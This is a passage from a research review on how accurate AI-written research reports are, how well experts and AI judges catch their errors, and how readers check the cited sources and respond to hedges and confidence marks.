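| Figures that are not public | The system fills the gap with an estimate or an invention | A report gives the profit of a private company that publishes no accounts | Reasoning, with indirect support from questions that have no answer |

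**Numbers.** In *NumTrace*, 95–99% of the numbers that the researchers could score passed a check of their digits and arithmetic, but 5–15% passed and still described the wrong thing. When asked how many shares of the game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing listed that number for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about group totals, about 91% of claims had the right digits, but fewer than half referred to the right holding.

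The 68–82% in the table depends partly on how the researchers defined these errors. They ignored scale when comparing digits, so a mix-up between dollars and thousands of dollars counts as a right number in the wrong place. They also included cases where the arithmetic was correct but the inputs or the choice of calculation was wrong. Without most of those arithmetic cases, the share is still 54–72%.

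*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI-written research papers. Among 256 numerical claims labeled by hand, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values that the AI had taken from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A simple test of whether a number appeared anywhere in the AI's files accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers, so finding the same number on a cited page is weak evidence that the claim is right. Images are a partial exception, because models do misread the digits in them. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) reports errors with small numerals, axis labels and table cells.

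**Merged facts.** Part of the gap between 62.0% and 3.8% exists because the tests differed. The judge checked excerpts only for support in the source document, but for summaries it also counted citation mistakes. However, MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were held to the stricter test and had mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences, so merging pages seems to be a large part of the problem. Merging may also help explain why support fell when agents made more searches.

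*LifeSearch* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes use current data when the user has asked about an earlier period, so a figure can be accurate today and still be the wrong answer. Undated pages are also risky. In an example from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), an undated post misled an agent with a price from another day.

Some errors come from confusion over names, but they are hard to quantify. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives the example of an AI pipeline that treated two noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived a century apart, as one person. A fact about one could have a good source and still be wrong about the other.

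Quotations are risky because a model normally generates them word by word, like the rest of its text, and nothing forces them to match the source page. *DeepFact* (2026) includes invented quotes among its types of error, along with dropped qualifiers such as "in low-resource settings".

**"Not found" entries.** An empty cell or a "not disclosed" is a claim that can be false, even though it seems cautious. In Luo and colleagues' study, official filings contradicted 402 claims by OpenAI's Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.5. In 132 of them, Codex had marked a figure as not disclosed when it was in the documents. Qwen made two such mistakes, and Claude and DeepSeek made none, so the problem varies greatly between systems.

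Filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims from each of the four systems, but 37–41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of these contradictions. The paper still leaves the results of its audit of "verified" claims blank, so we can't tell how many errors the checking software missed.

Missing facts are harder to recognize on the open web, where no fixed set of documents shows what the system should have found. Zhan and colleagues tested this with 25 questions that had answers and 25 that they had altered to have none. Salesforce's agent reported no answer for 80% of the unanswerable questions and 80% of all 50, so users could learn almost nothing from that reply about whether an answer existed. Gemini's agent reported no answer for 14% of all the questions but for none of the unanswerable ones, so all of its "no answer" replies,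 about seven, must have been wrong. These questions were unusually hard, and the best agent got only 28% of the answerable ones right.

The same test is the closest evidence on **figures that are not public**. Gemini's agent never recognized an unanswerable question, and Grok's did so only 8% of the time. But those questions were unanswerable because their conditions were contradictory, whereas a private figure exists but nobody outside the company can see it. Estimates of a private figure may also be online, and an agent could repeat one without saying that it is an estimate. The citation would then lead to a real page with the same number, even though the company had never published the figure.

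## Can experts or a second AI model tell which claims are wrong?

Experts and AI checkers both miss many wrong claims and reject some sound ones. In a March 2026 study, specialists working unaided judged 61% of test claims correctly, and they reached 91% after weighing evidence from a series of AI checkers. AI checkers do fairly well at comparing one claim with one short passage, but badly at grading a whole report. Most published figures for the share of claims that are supported come from AI checkers, so the checkers' mistakes affect those figures as well as readers' own checks.

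### Specialists checking reports in their own field

For *DeepFact*, researchers at Duke University and Amazon recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote questions in their specialty, and deep research agents answered them with long reports. The students picked the reports they felt most confident checking, then judged about 40 claims from each.

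About a quarter of the claims, 143 in all, were hidden tests. The researchers had planted a mistake in 120 of them, such as a reversed cause and effect or a dropped qualifier. The other 23 had clear support in their sources. The students got 60.8% of the test claims right, although they reported high confidence. When the researchers revealed the answers, the students agreed with 99.3% of them, so errors in the answer key can't explain the low score.

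Of the test claims, 120 contained a planted mistake and 23 were sound, so a student who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The students' 60.8% score therefore mainly reflects how often specialists notice a planted mistake. It amounts to 87 correct verdicts. Assuming each verdict counts simply as supported or unsupported, the students caught between 64 (53%) and 87 (73%) of the mistakes, depending on how many of the sound claims they judged correctly.

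Checking claims is slow and tiring, even for experts. One difficult claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. In a pilot, checkers' attention faded over long sessions, and they were slower and less accurate on topics even slightly outside their specialty. Senior academics were often worse than PhD students at checking fine details.

### Letting a checker dispute the answer

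The researchers then tried a procedure they call audit-then-score, which allows for errors in the answer key. The students' verdicts form the first version of the key. An AI checker judges the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the key, it has to submit its verdict with evidence. A student compares the two arguments and changes the key only if the checker's argument is stronger. The researchers score the checker after these revisions, then repeat the process with a better checker.

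Over three rounds, the students' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The table shows the first round's results, with the published percentages converted into numbers of claims.

| Student's first verdict | AI checker's verdict | Student's final verdict | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
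| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

When only the checker was right, the students accepted its verdict in 32 of 40 cases. When only the students were right, they gave up their correct verdict for the checker's in 4 of 23. No student corrected their verdict on any of the 16 claims that both had misjudged. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the checker's evidence rather than from a second look, although the study had no group that looked again without AI help.

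The auditors were careful. The researchers had warned them that the AI and their own earlier verdicts could both be wrong, and full payment depended on passing the hidden tests. Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims over the whole project, or about 25 minutes per claim. The three rounds of auditing took only about a third of the experts' time on the test claims.

The AI checker built for the study agreed with the final answer key on 87.2% of claims when it ran on GPT-5, while older fact-checking programs agreed on 53–59%. The checker had an advantage, because the key includes revisions it had proposed. With GPT-4.1, it scored 83.4% and cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350.

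### AI checkers and planted mistakes

In an early test of AI checking, run in autumn 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 2 of 39 deliberate errors in a table of facts that a person had taken from ten documents on health and planning policy (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*). It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved entries that the researchers had swapped between documents, and gave page numbers where it had supposedly found them. The researchers used one simple prompt for five documents at a time, and the model is now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model can do with a better procedure.

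Newer models do much better on single claims. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Many of the claims contained planted errors. For example, one claim described a Taylor series, which can approximate a mathematical function, as a finite sum, but the textbook it cited defines the series as an infinite sum. The citations were good in 18.4% of the pairs, a far smaller share than in an ordinary report.

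The published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 3% of the bad citations and rejected about a third of the good ones, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted about 14% of the bad ones and rejected about 19% of the good ones. With identical pages and claims, about 15% of the citations would therefore count as supported if Claude Opus 4.6 were the judge and about 26% if GPT-5.4 mini were, so the choice of judge can change a published support rate substantially. More expensive judges weren't clearly better. Claude Opus 4.6 cost nearly 50 times as much per verdict as the cheapest of the eight judges, but their overall scores on this task were too close to separate statistically.

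The answer key in that test also came partly from AI. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, labeled every pair, and a person then reviewed their verdicts. On the 115 pairs where the models disagreed about whether the source supported the claim, each model matched the person's decision only 43–67% of the time. These were the hardest cases by design, and a reader would most want help with them.

Judges do worst when grading long work as a whole. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers at Yale University and IBM started with research agents' reports and records of the steps behind them. An AI editor inserted one fault into a copy of each, and two people confirmed the fault. The judge then scored the original and the faulty copy separately, and passed only if it gave the original a higher score.

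| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in using tools | Faults in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open model) | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

Ties count as failures in this test, and a judge can easily give the same mark to two reports that differ in one passage, so a judge can score below 50% without usually preferring the faulty copy. The test shows that the overall mark often doesn't change when a fault appears, which is a good reason not to trust an AI's general verdict that a report is accurate.

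Scores rose when the judge graded only the passage containing the change. On reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 32.5% to 56.9%, and GPT-5.4 from 38.0% to 55.3%. Part of that gain comes from the judge no longer having to search for the fault. Some problems, such as straying from the topic, were instead easier to spot in the full text.

### How often judges agree with people

Agreement is highest when the judge is given the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), an AI judge decided whether exact quotations supported medical claims. It agreed with one human annotator on 91% of 70 quotation-claim pairs and with a second on 89%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 91%.

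Agreement drops when the verdicts require finer distinctions. The checker in *GANDR* (2026) sorted claims in legal answers into four verdicts, and chose the same one as two law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time. The annotators matched each other 88.5% of the time. The checker and the annotators often both marked a claim as lacking full support but differed on what was wrong with it, so the checker's flags were more useful than its explanations.

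AI judges also differ in strictness. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that several AI judges agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that the annotator considered supported. Grok 4.1 Fast, which Xu and colleagues also used to judge Google's AI Overviews, agreed least with the annotators and tended to be lenient. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an AI judge agreed with a person on 80.4% of the fields in a set of references and reported more errors than the person did.

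### What a fallible checker leaves behind

Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, of which 11% are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Sound claims | 89 | 801 | 890 |
| All claims | 177 | 823 | 1,000 |

About half the flagged claims are sound, because the report has eight times as many sound claims as wrong ones. Deleting every flagged claim would remove 89 sound claims along with 88 wrong ones. Of the 823 unflagged claims, 22 (2.7%) are wrong.

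How reliable the same checker is depends on how many of a report's claims are wrong. If 2% were wrong, 86% of its flags would be mistaken. If 40% were wrong, 16% of its flags would be mistaken, but 13% of the claims it didn't flag would be wrong.

A researcher who used this checker to measure the original report would find 177 flags in 1,000 claims and publish an error rate of 17.7% instead of 11%. With this checker, the published rate is too high whenever fewer than a third of claims are wrong, and too low when more than a third are. If the researcher knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the figure:

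True error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the corrected rate is (17.7% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or 11%. The correction is only as accurate as the 80% and 10% rates, which have to come from people checking a sample of the judge's verdicts.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a real case with similar numbers. An AI system converted 714 sentences about who may use which records into computer rules, and made mistakes in 31 of them. A second model, helped by some fixed checks, flagged 73 sentences, including 24 of the 31 with mistakes. The other 49 flags, about two thirds, were false alarms, and 7 of the 641 unflagged sentences (1.1%) still had a mistake.

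The study's main checker, a different model, found 26 of the 31 real mistakes (84%) and 94.6% of the 650 mistakes that the researchers planted. Tests with planted errors may therefore make checkers seem better than they are in ordinary use, although 31 is a small sample and the real mistakes were of somewhat different kinds.

### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

The worked example assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every wrong claim. This is too optimistic if the checker tends to misread the same things as the model that wrote the report. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the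 same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Suppose the checker makes the same error that produced half of the 110 wrong claims, and so accepts all 55 of them. If it still catches 80% of the other 55 and flags sound claims as often as before, it would catch 44 of the 110 wrong claims, or 40%.

| | Every wrong claim equally likely to be caught | Checker shares half the mistakes |
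|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 88 of 110 | 44 of 110 |
| Flags that are mistaken | 50% | 67% |
| Unflagged claims that are still wrong | 2.7% | 7.6% |

The reader now has less reason to trust the checker, whether or not it flags a claim. Running the same checker again wouldn't help with the 55 shared mistakes and could add more false alarms.

The one-half figure is an assumption, but a test at the software company Box suggests that it isn't far-fetched. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, Han and Jalagam (2025) had one model extract facts such as dates and party names from contracts, and a second model grade and correct them. The first model's answers were right 73.3% of the time, and the corrected ones 80.5%. But the two models' answers matched 86.3% of the time, so the second model must have left at least about half of the wrong answers unchanged. It saw the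 first model's answers before giving its own and may have deferred to them, which would leave errors in place just as a shared misunderstanding would. The test also used older models.

Choosing a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that both kinds, including more expensive versions, made mistakes in the same places.

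Still, a second checker can find some of what the first one misses. In the access-control study, one judge missed 7 of the 31 real mistakes and another missed 5, and both missed the same 4. If their misses had been unrelated, we would expect about one shared miss. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract the same data from orthopedic studies. At least one model was fully correct in over 95% of fields, but a person would still have to work out which one.

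Some shared mistakes come from the web rather than from the models. A second model that opens the blog post about the invented hot-dog championship will find the same claim the first one did.

It is less clear how well a model can check its own work. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study plan published in June, describes this as still unknown for data extraction. The researchers intend to give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a sample of its own correct and incorrect entries and count how many of the errors it finds and fixes.

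### How often people get facts wrong

An AI error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make mistakes at the same work. The best evidence on human error comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers copy facts from many published studies into a table.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data during six real reviews, using 9,341 pieces of data. Teams working without AI got 11.0% wrong, including 2.7% that were major errors. Teams in which a person checked an older Claude model's work got 9.0% wrong, including 2.5% that were major errors, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

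Older studies found higher rates, partly because they counted different things. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) collected several of these studies in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*.

| Study of human extraction | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues, 2025 | Data items that were wrong or missing | 11.0% |
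| Horton and colleagues, 2010 | Inaccuracies and omissions | 24–28% |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2013 | Differences from the researchers' own review, by outcome | 8–42% |
| Jones and colleagues, 2005 | Whole reviews with at least one error | 50% |

The 50% is the share of reviews that contained an error, not the share of data that was wrong. It is easy to misquote because Mathes and colleagues summarize the evidence as extraction errors of "up to 50%". Strict definitions of an error also raise the rates. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30% for one person working alone, which counts "any small discrepancy from the reference standard". In the 2010 experiment, people with years of experience made about as many errors as beginners.

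The 11.0% error rate for human teams includes facts that they left out, which were the most common error, while the 11% rate of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews covers only claims that the overviews made. The similar figures therefore don't show that people and machines are equally reliable. The closer human figure is 1.1%, because 98.9% of the values that the teams entered were right. Even that comparison is loose, because the human study measured whether values were accurate, while the AI Overviews study measured whether claims were supported. The human reviewers also already had the papers they were working from, while Google's system had to find its sources.

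The fairest comparison for web research is the WideSearch benchmark. People working alone scored about 20 points higher in cell F1 than the best systems of 2025, but only two points higher than SearchOS in 2026. This human baseline is rough because people did only 20 tasks. The extraction studies give no human baseline for long cited reports because they don't measure how often people's citations support their sentences.

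When researchers use people's work as the answer key, human mistakes can also make AI look worse than it is. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* tested a model against routine hospital records of cancer treatment. The model's values differed from the records in 8.6% of cases, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the records were wrong. The model may therefore have been right in some of the cases where the two differed.

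Even a fair average can hide the fact that people and models have trouble with different things. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model extracting data from ultrasound reports got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, close to human accuracy. It got only 77.3% right on fields that required choosing a category, where it had to interpret negations and match synonyms to a fixed list of terms. A comparison could therefore favor the model if the table is mostly dates, or the person if it is full of judgments about what a report means.

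## Do readers check the sources, and what helps them judge?

Readers seldom open the sources behind an AI answer. In March 2025, American adults clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to Google pages with an AI Overview. People check far more often in experiments, but many check every answer or none, and they usually check wrong answers no more often than right ones. Links to sources have helped people reject some wrong answers, but explanations and word-by-word confidence marks have made them agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

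### How often people open a source

Researchers at the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). The panel made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of searches produced an AI overview, so the 1% represents only about 100 to 200 clicks.

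Because the researchers didn't see what was on people's screens, they ran the same searches again on April 10 and 11 and saved up to three of the sources each overview cited. They counted a click if the next page a person had visited was one of those sources. This method misses clicks on a fourth or fifth source, and on any source that Google had replaced by April. It can also count someone who reached a cited page through the ordinary results. But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would have opened none of the cited sources in 97% of visits.

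People also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was an overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. Both differences remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits.

These results don't prove that overviews stop people from checking. Google may show overviews more often for questions that one sentence can answer, and someone who wants a film's release date has little reason to read further. People can also check an overview by opening an ordinary result or searching again, and the 1% figure doesn't count either of these.

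Results for chat assistants are similar. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had graded as poor. They graded those references in July 2025 but give no date for the user study.

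Twelve students are too few for precise rates, and it's unclear from the paper whether the percentages are shares of links or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the students clicked on 12% of the links, they opened about one per answer, which is fairly diligent. But if they clicked on a link in 12% of the answers, they accepted most answers without opening any links.

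### Why experiments give higher rates

Three larger experiments found more clicking. In each, participants saw answers that the researchers had prepared, half of them wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used difficult trivia, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used medical questions, as did *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026).

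| Study | Participants | Task | How often they clicked on a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults, March 2025 | Their own searches | About 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates, published 2026 | Judging live answers | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025, online | 308 US adults, August 2024 | Trivia with prepared answers | 25.8% of answers that had links |
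| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 290 US adults who saw AI answers, September 2023 | Medical questions with prepared answers | 31–35% of answers |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 48 US adults who saw no confidence marks, published 2026 | Medical questions with prepared answers | 55.7% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025, thinking aloud | 16 people | Questions put to ChatGPT | 63.8% |

At home, a wrong answer to an idle question does little harm. In the experiments, the participants' whole task was to answer correctly, and the researchers chose questions that few people could answer from memory. Villavicencio and colleagues also put a search panel beside each answer and recruited mostly university graduates. Many of their participants said they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

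In the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, the 16 people who described their thoughts aloud clicked links more than twice as often as the 308 who took part online. Talking through a decision may make people more careful. The researchers had also asked the 16 not to search the web themselves, so ChatGPT's links were their only outside check. Because the setting matters this much, rates like these are better for comparing one display with another than for estimating how often people check in daily life.

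Asking people whether they check sources isn't reliable either. In the 2024 experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, about twice as often as they clicked. Some may have exaggerated, but others counted reading the list of links as using them. One participant accepted an answer if a link's title agreed with it.

### Who checks, and when

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied whether people check a chatbot's answers when checking is easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's prepared answer and a button that opened Google's results. Three of the six answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited. The experiment ended before November 29, apparently in 2025.

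Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and the other 54 did so for some. The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues had a similar split, but a larger share of its participants, 189 of 308, never clicked on a source. Another 45 clicked in all four tasks that included sources. Those 45 people were 15% of the sample but accounted for 57% of the answers on which anyone clicked.

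In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were more likely to visit ordinary web pages if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference. Kim and colleagues also found no significant difference in 2025, when participants clicked links in 25–28% of the correct answers that had them and 22–28% of the wrong ones. If people can't tell which answers need checking, someone who checks a third of them will check only about a third of the wrong ones.

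Click rates for citations leave out much of the checking that readers do, since someone who never clicks on a citation may check in another way. In the chatbot experiment, only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. The search button encouraged people to look elsewhere, so the share may be higher without one.

The count of 63 people who never visited an ordinary page is probably too low. Many people left the study when they learned they would have to install the extension. The researchers also removed participants who had rushed through and agreed with every answer, and some who had used neither the chatbot nor any other source. Those exclusions improve the data on people who were paying attention, but they remove some of the people least likely to check.

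Participants who visited more ordinary pages were not more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, so a search could lead people to a page that made the same mistake as the chatbot. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but several sources name Asian elephants, which did so in a better-known study from 2006. A participant who found one of those sources would seem to have confirmed the chatbot's wrong answer.

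Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI as a check, though their data only weakly support that advice. Participants who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so they may have just been better at this kind of task. A second model can also make the same mistakes as the first.

People who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right but worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly and used emojis, although they checked about as often as those who had a neutral chatbot.

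### Links and explanations

The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of links and explanations. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Some of Theta's responses contained only a one-sentence answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Confidence in their final answer when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
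|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

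Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six. People therefore relied on the answers more appropriately, but they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When a response had both links and an explanation, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it had neither.

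Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Some were right to be confident, because they had checked and corrected the answer. But most people given a wrong answer with links didn't correct it, so the average confidence of 5.43 includes many who were fairly sure of a mistake.

When the AI gave a wrong answer with links, participants opened one only a quarter of the time. They ended up with the correct answer 37.0% of the time when they opened a link, 24.2% when they left the links unopened, and 19.5% when there were no links. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so we can't attribute the whole difference to what they read.

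That is a poor result given that all the links led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information. In practice, a page on the right topic often lacks the claim it is cited for, as the tests of long reports showed. The researchers warn that bad links could even do harm by making an answer look trustworthy without giving people the means to correct it.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one for the Brazil question said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with these three explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other nine, which were consistent. Three questions are too few for a firm estimate of the effect, but they show that a reader can sometimes catch an error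 without opening a source, although most people didn't.

### Hedged wording

The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues tested what happens when an AI expresses doubt. The researchers used answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave to eight medical questions. One group saw the answers unchanged. For a second group, half the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI answers and could use the web.

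| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. But people with no AI were the most accurate, and they finished faster than those who saw unhedged answers. The first-person hedges therefore mostly recovered the accuracy that people had lost by consulting an AI that was wrong half the time.

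The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so readers couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). The hedges may have made them warier of the system in general. Wariness helps when half the answers are wrong, but it could lead people to reject good answers from a system that is usually right. A model that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful, but this experiment didn't test one.

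Hedging prompted some checking. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They also became less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid this wording even if it makes their users more accurate.

### Confidence marks

Confidence marks are meant to show readers which parts of an answer are uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues divided 192 people into four groups of 48 and showed them the same eight medical answers, written by GPT-4o mini. One group saw no marks. A second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw words highlighted in red, with a darker shade where the model had been less certain.

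| Marks | Agreed with the AI | Clicked on a link | Searched the web | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Word-level marks raised agreement with right answers by about six points, but they also raised agreement with wrong answers by six to 11 points (the paper's text and table give different figures), which offset any gain.

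The word-level scores come from the probability that the model assigned to each word as it wrote. They measure how predictable the wording was, and the wording of a false sentence can be highly predictable. An answer with little red may look as if it has passed a check, which could explain why people agreed more. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to look up, while others called them visual noise.

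The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking, and some participants said the AI had already summarized everything they needed. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have relied on the scores instead of checking elsewhere. This is risky because the scores came from the same model as the answer, and such scores are often too high.

But the drop in checking did no measurable harm here. People who saw the diagram accepted about as many wrong answers as the group without marks. They ran searches to check 33.9% of wrong answers and only 15.7% of right ones, so they seem to have saved effort mostly where the answer was right. The group without marks showed no significant difference in searching between right and wrong answers. The diagram group still opened fewer links on wrong answers than the unmarked group did on answers overall. The study used only eight questions, so the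 difference in searching may not carry over to other material.

Readers can also misjudge hard material even after checking it. One participant said they had verified the information carefully and felt very confident, but they got half the questions wrong.

### Evidence beside each claim

With most of the displays above, readers have to find the relevant passage in a source themselves. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that partly automates this search. It splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Readers can see the evidence for each claim in the answer and which claims have none. They can also see claims in the papers that the answer left out, which ordinary citations don't show.

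The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface was already better than most products, because clicking a citation showed the exact passage from the paper.

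| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants' trust fell, but they kept about as much of the AI's text. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest change. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and more than half the participants mentioned time pressure. Several complained that the system was slow, and one said the time limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. The interface was also cluttered on a laptop.

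The measure of reliance is also crude. It counts how many words people changed, so someone who checked every claim and found no problems would appear to rely on the AI completely, while someone who rewrote the draft for style would appear skeptical. The result shows that seeing the evidence didn't make people edit more, but not whether they corrected more errors.

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, compared simpler ways of displaying sources. They asked 372 people to write short essays on policy questions, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, with help from a live AI model that searched the web. The four displays had the same information about each source but put it in different places:

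- a list that stayed hidden until the person opened it
- a card that appeared when the person hovered over a citation
- a list of cards at the end of each response
- a sidebar with each card next to its citation

The hover cards made it easier to check sources while working. As the number of citations increased, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others on critical thinking and on combining evidence. An automated system scored the essays, so the scores aren't direct evidence that people spotted more false claims.

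Everyone also had to cite at least four sources and watch a video about how to use their display. The experiment is therefore useful for choosing a layout for people already working with sources, but it can't show whether a sidebar would lead someone to look at sources they would otherwise ignore.

### Cheaper checking or a more convincing answer?

A display can help people catch errors only if what they see is different when the answer is wrong. In the 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. With an explanation alone, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. With links alone, right answers averaged 4.45 and wrong ones 3.90. The AI could write an equally persuasive explanation for a right or wrong answer, but it couldn't control what the linked pages said.

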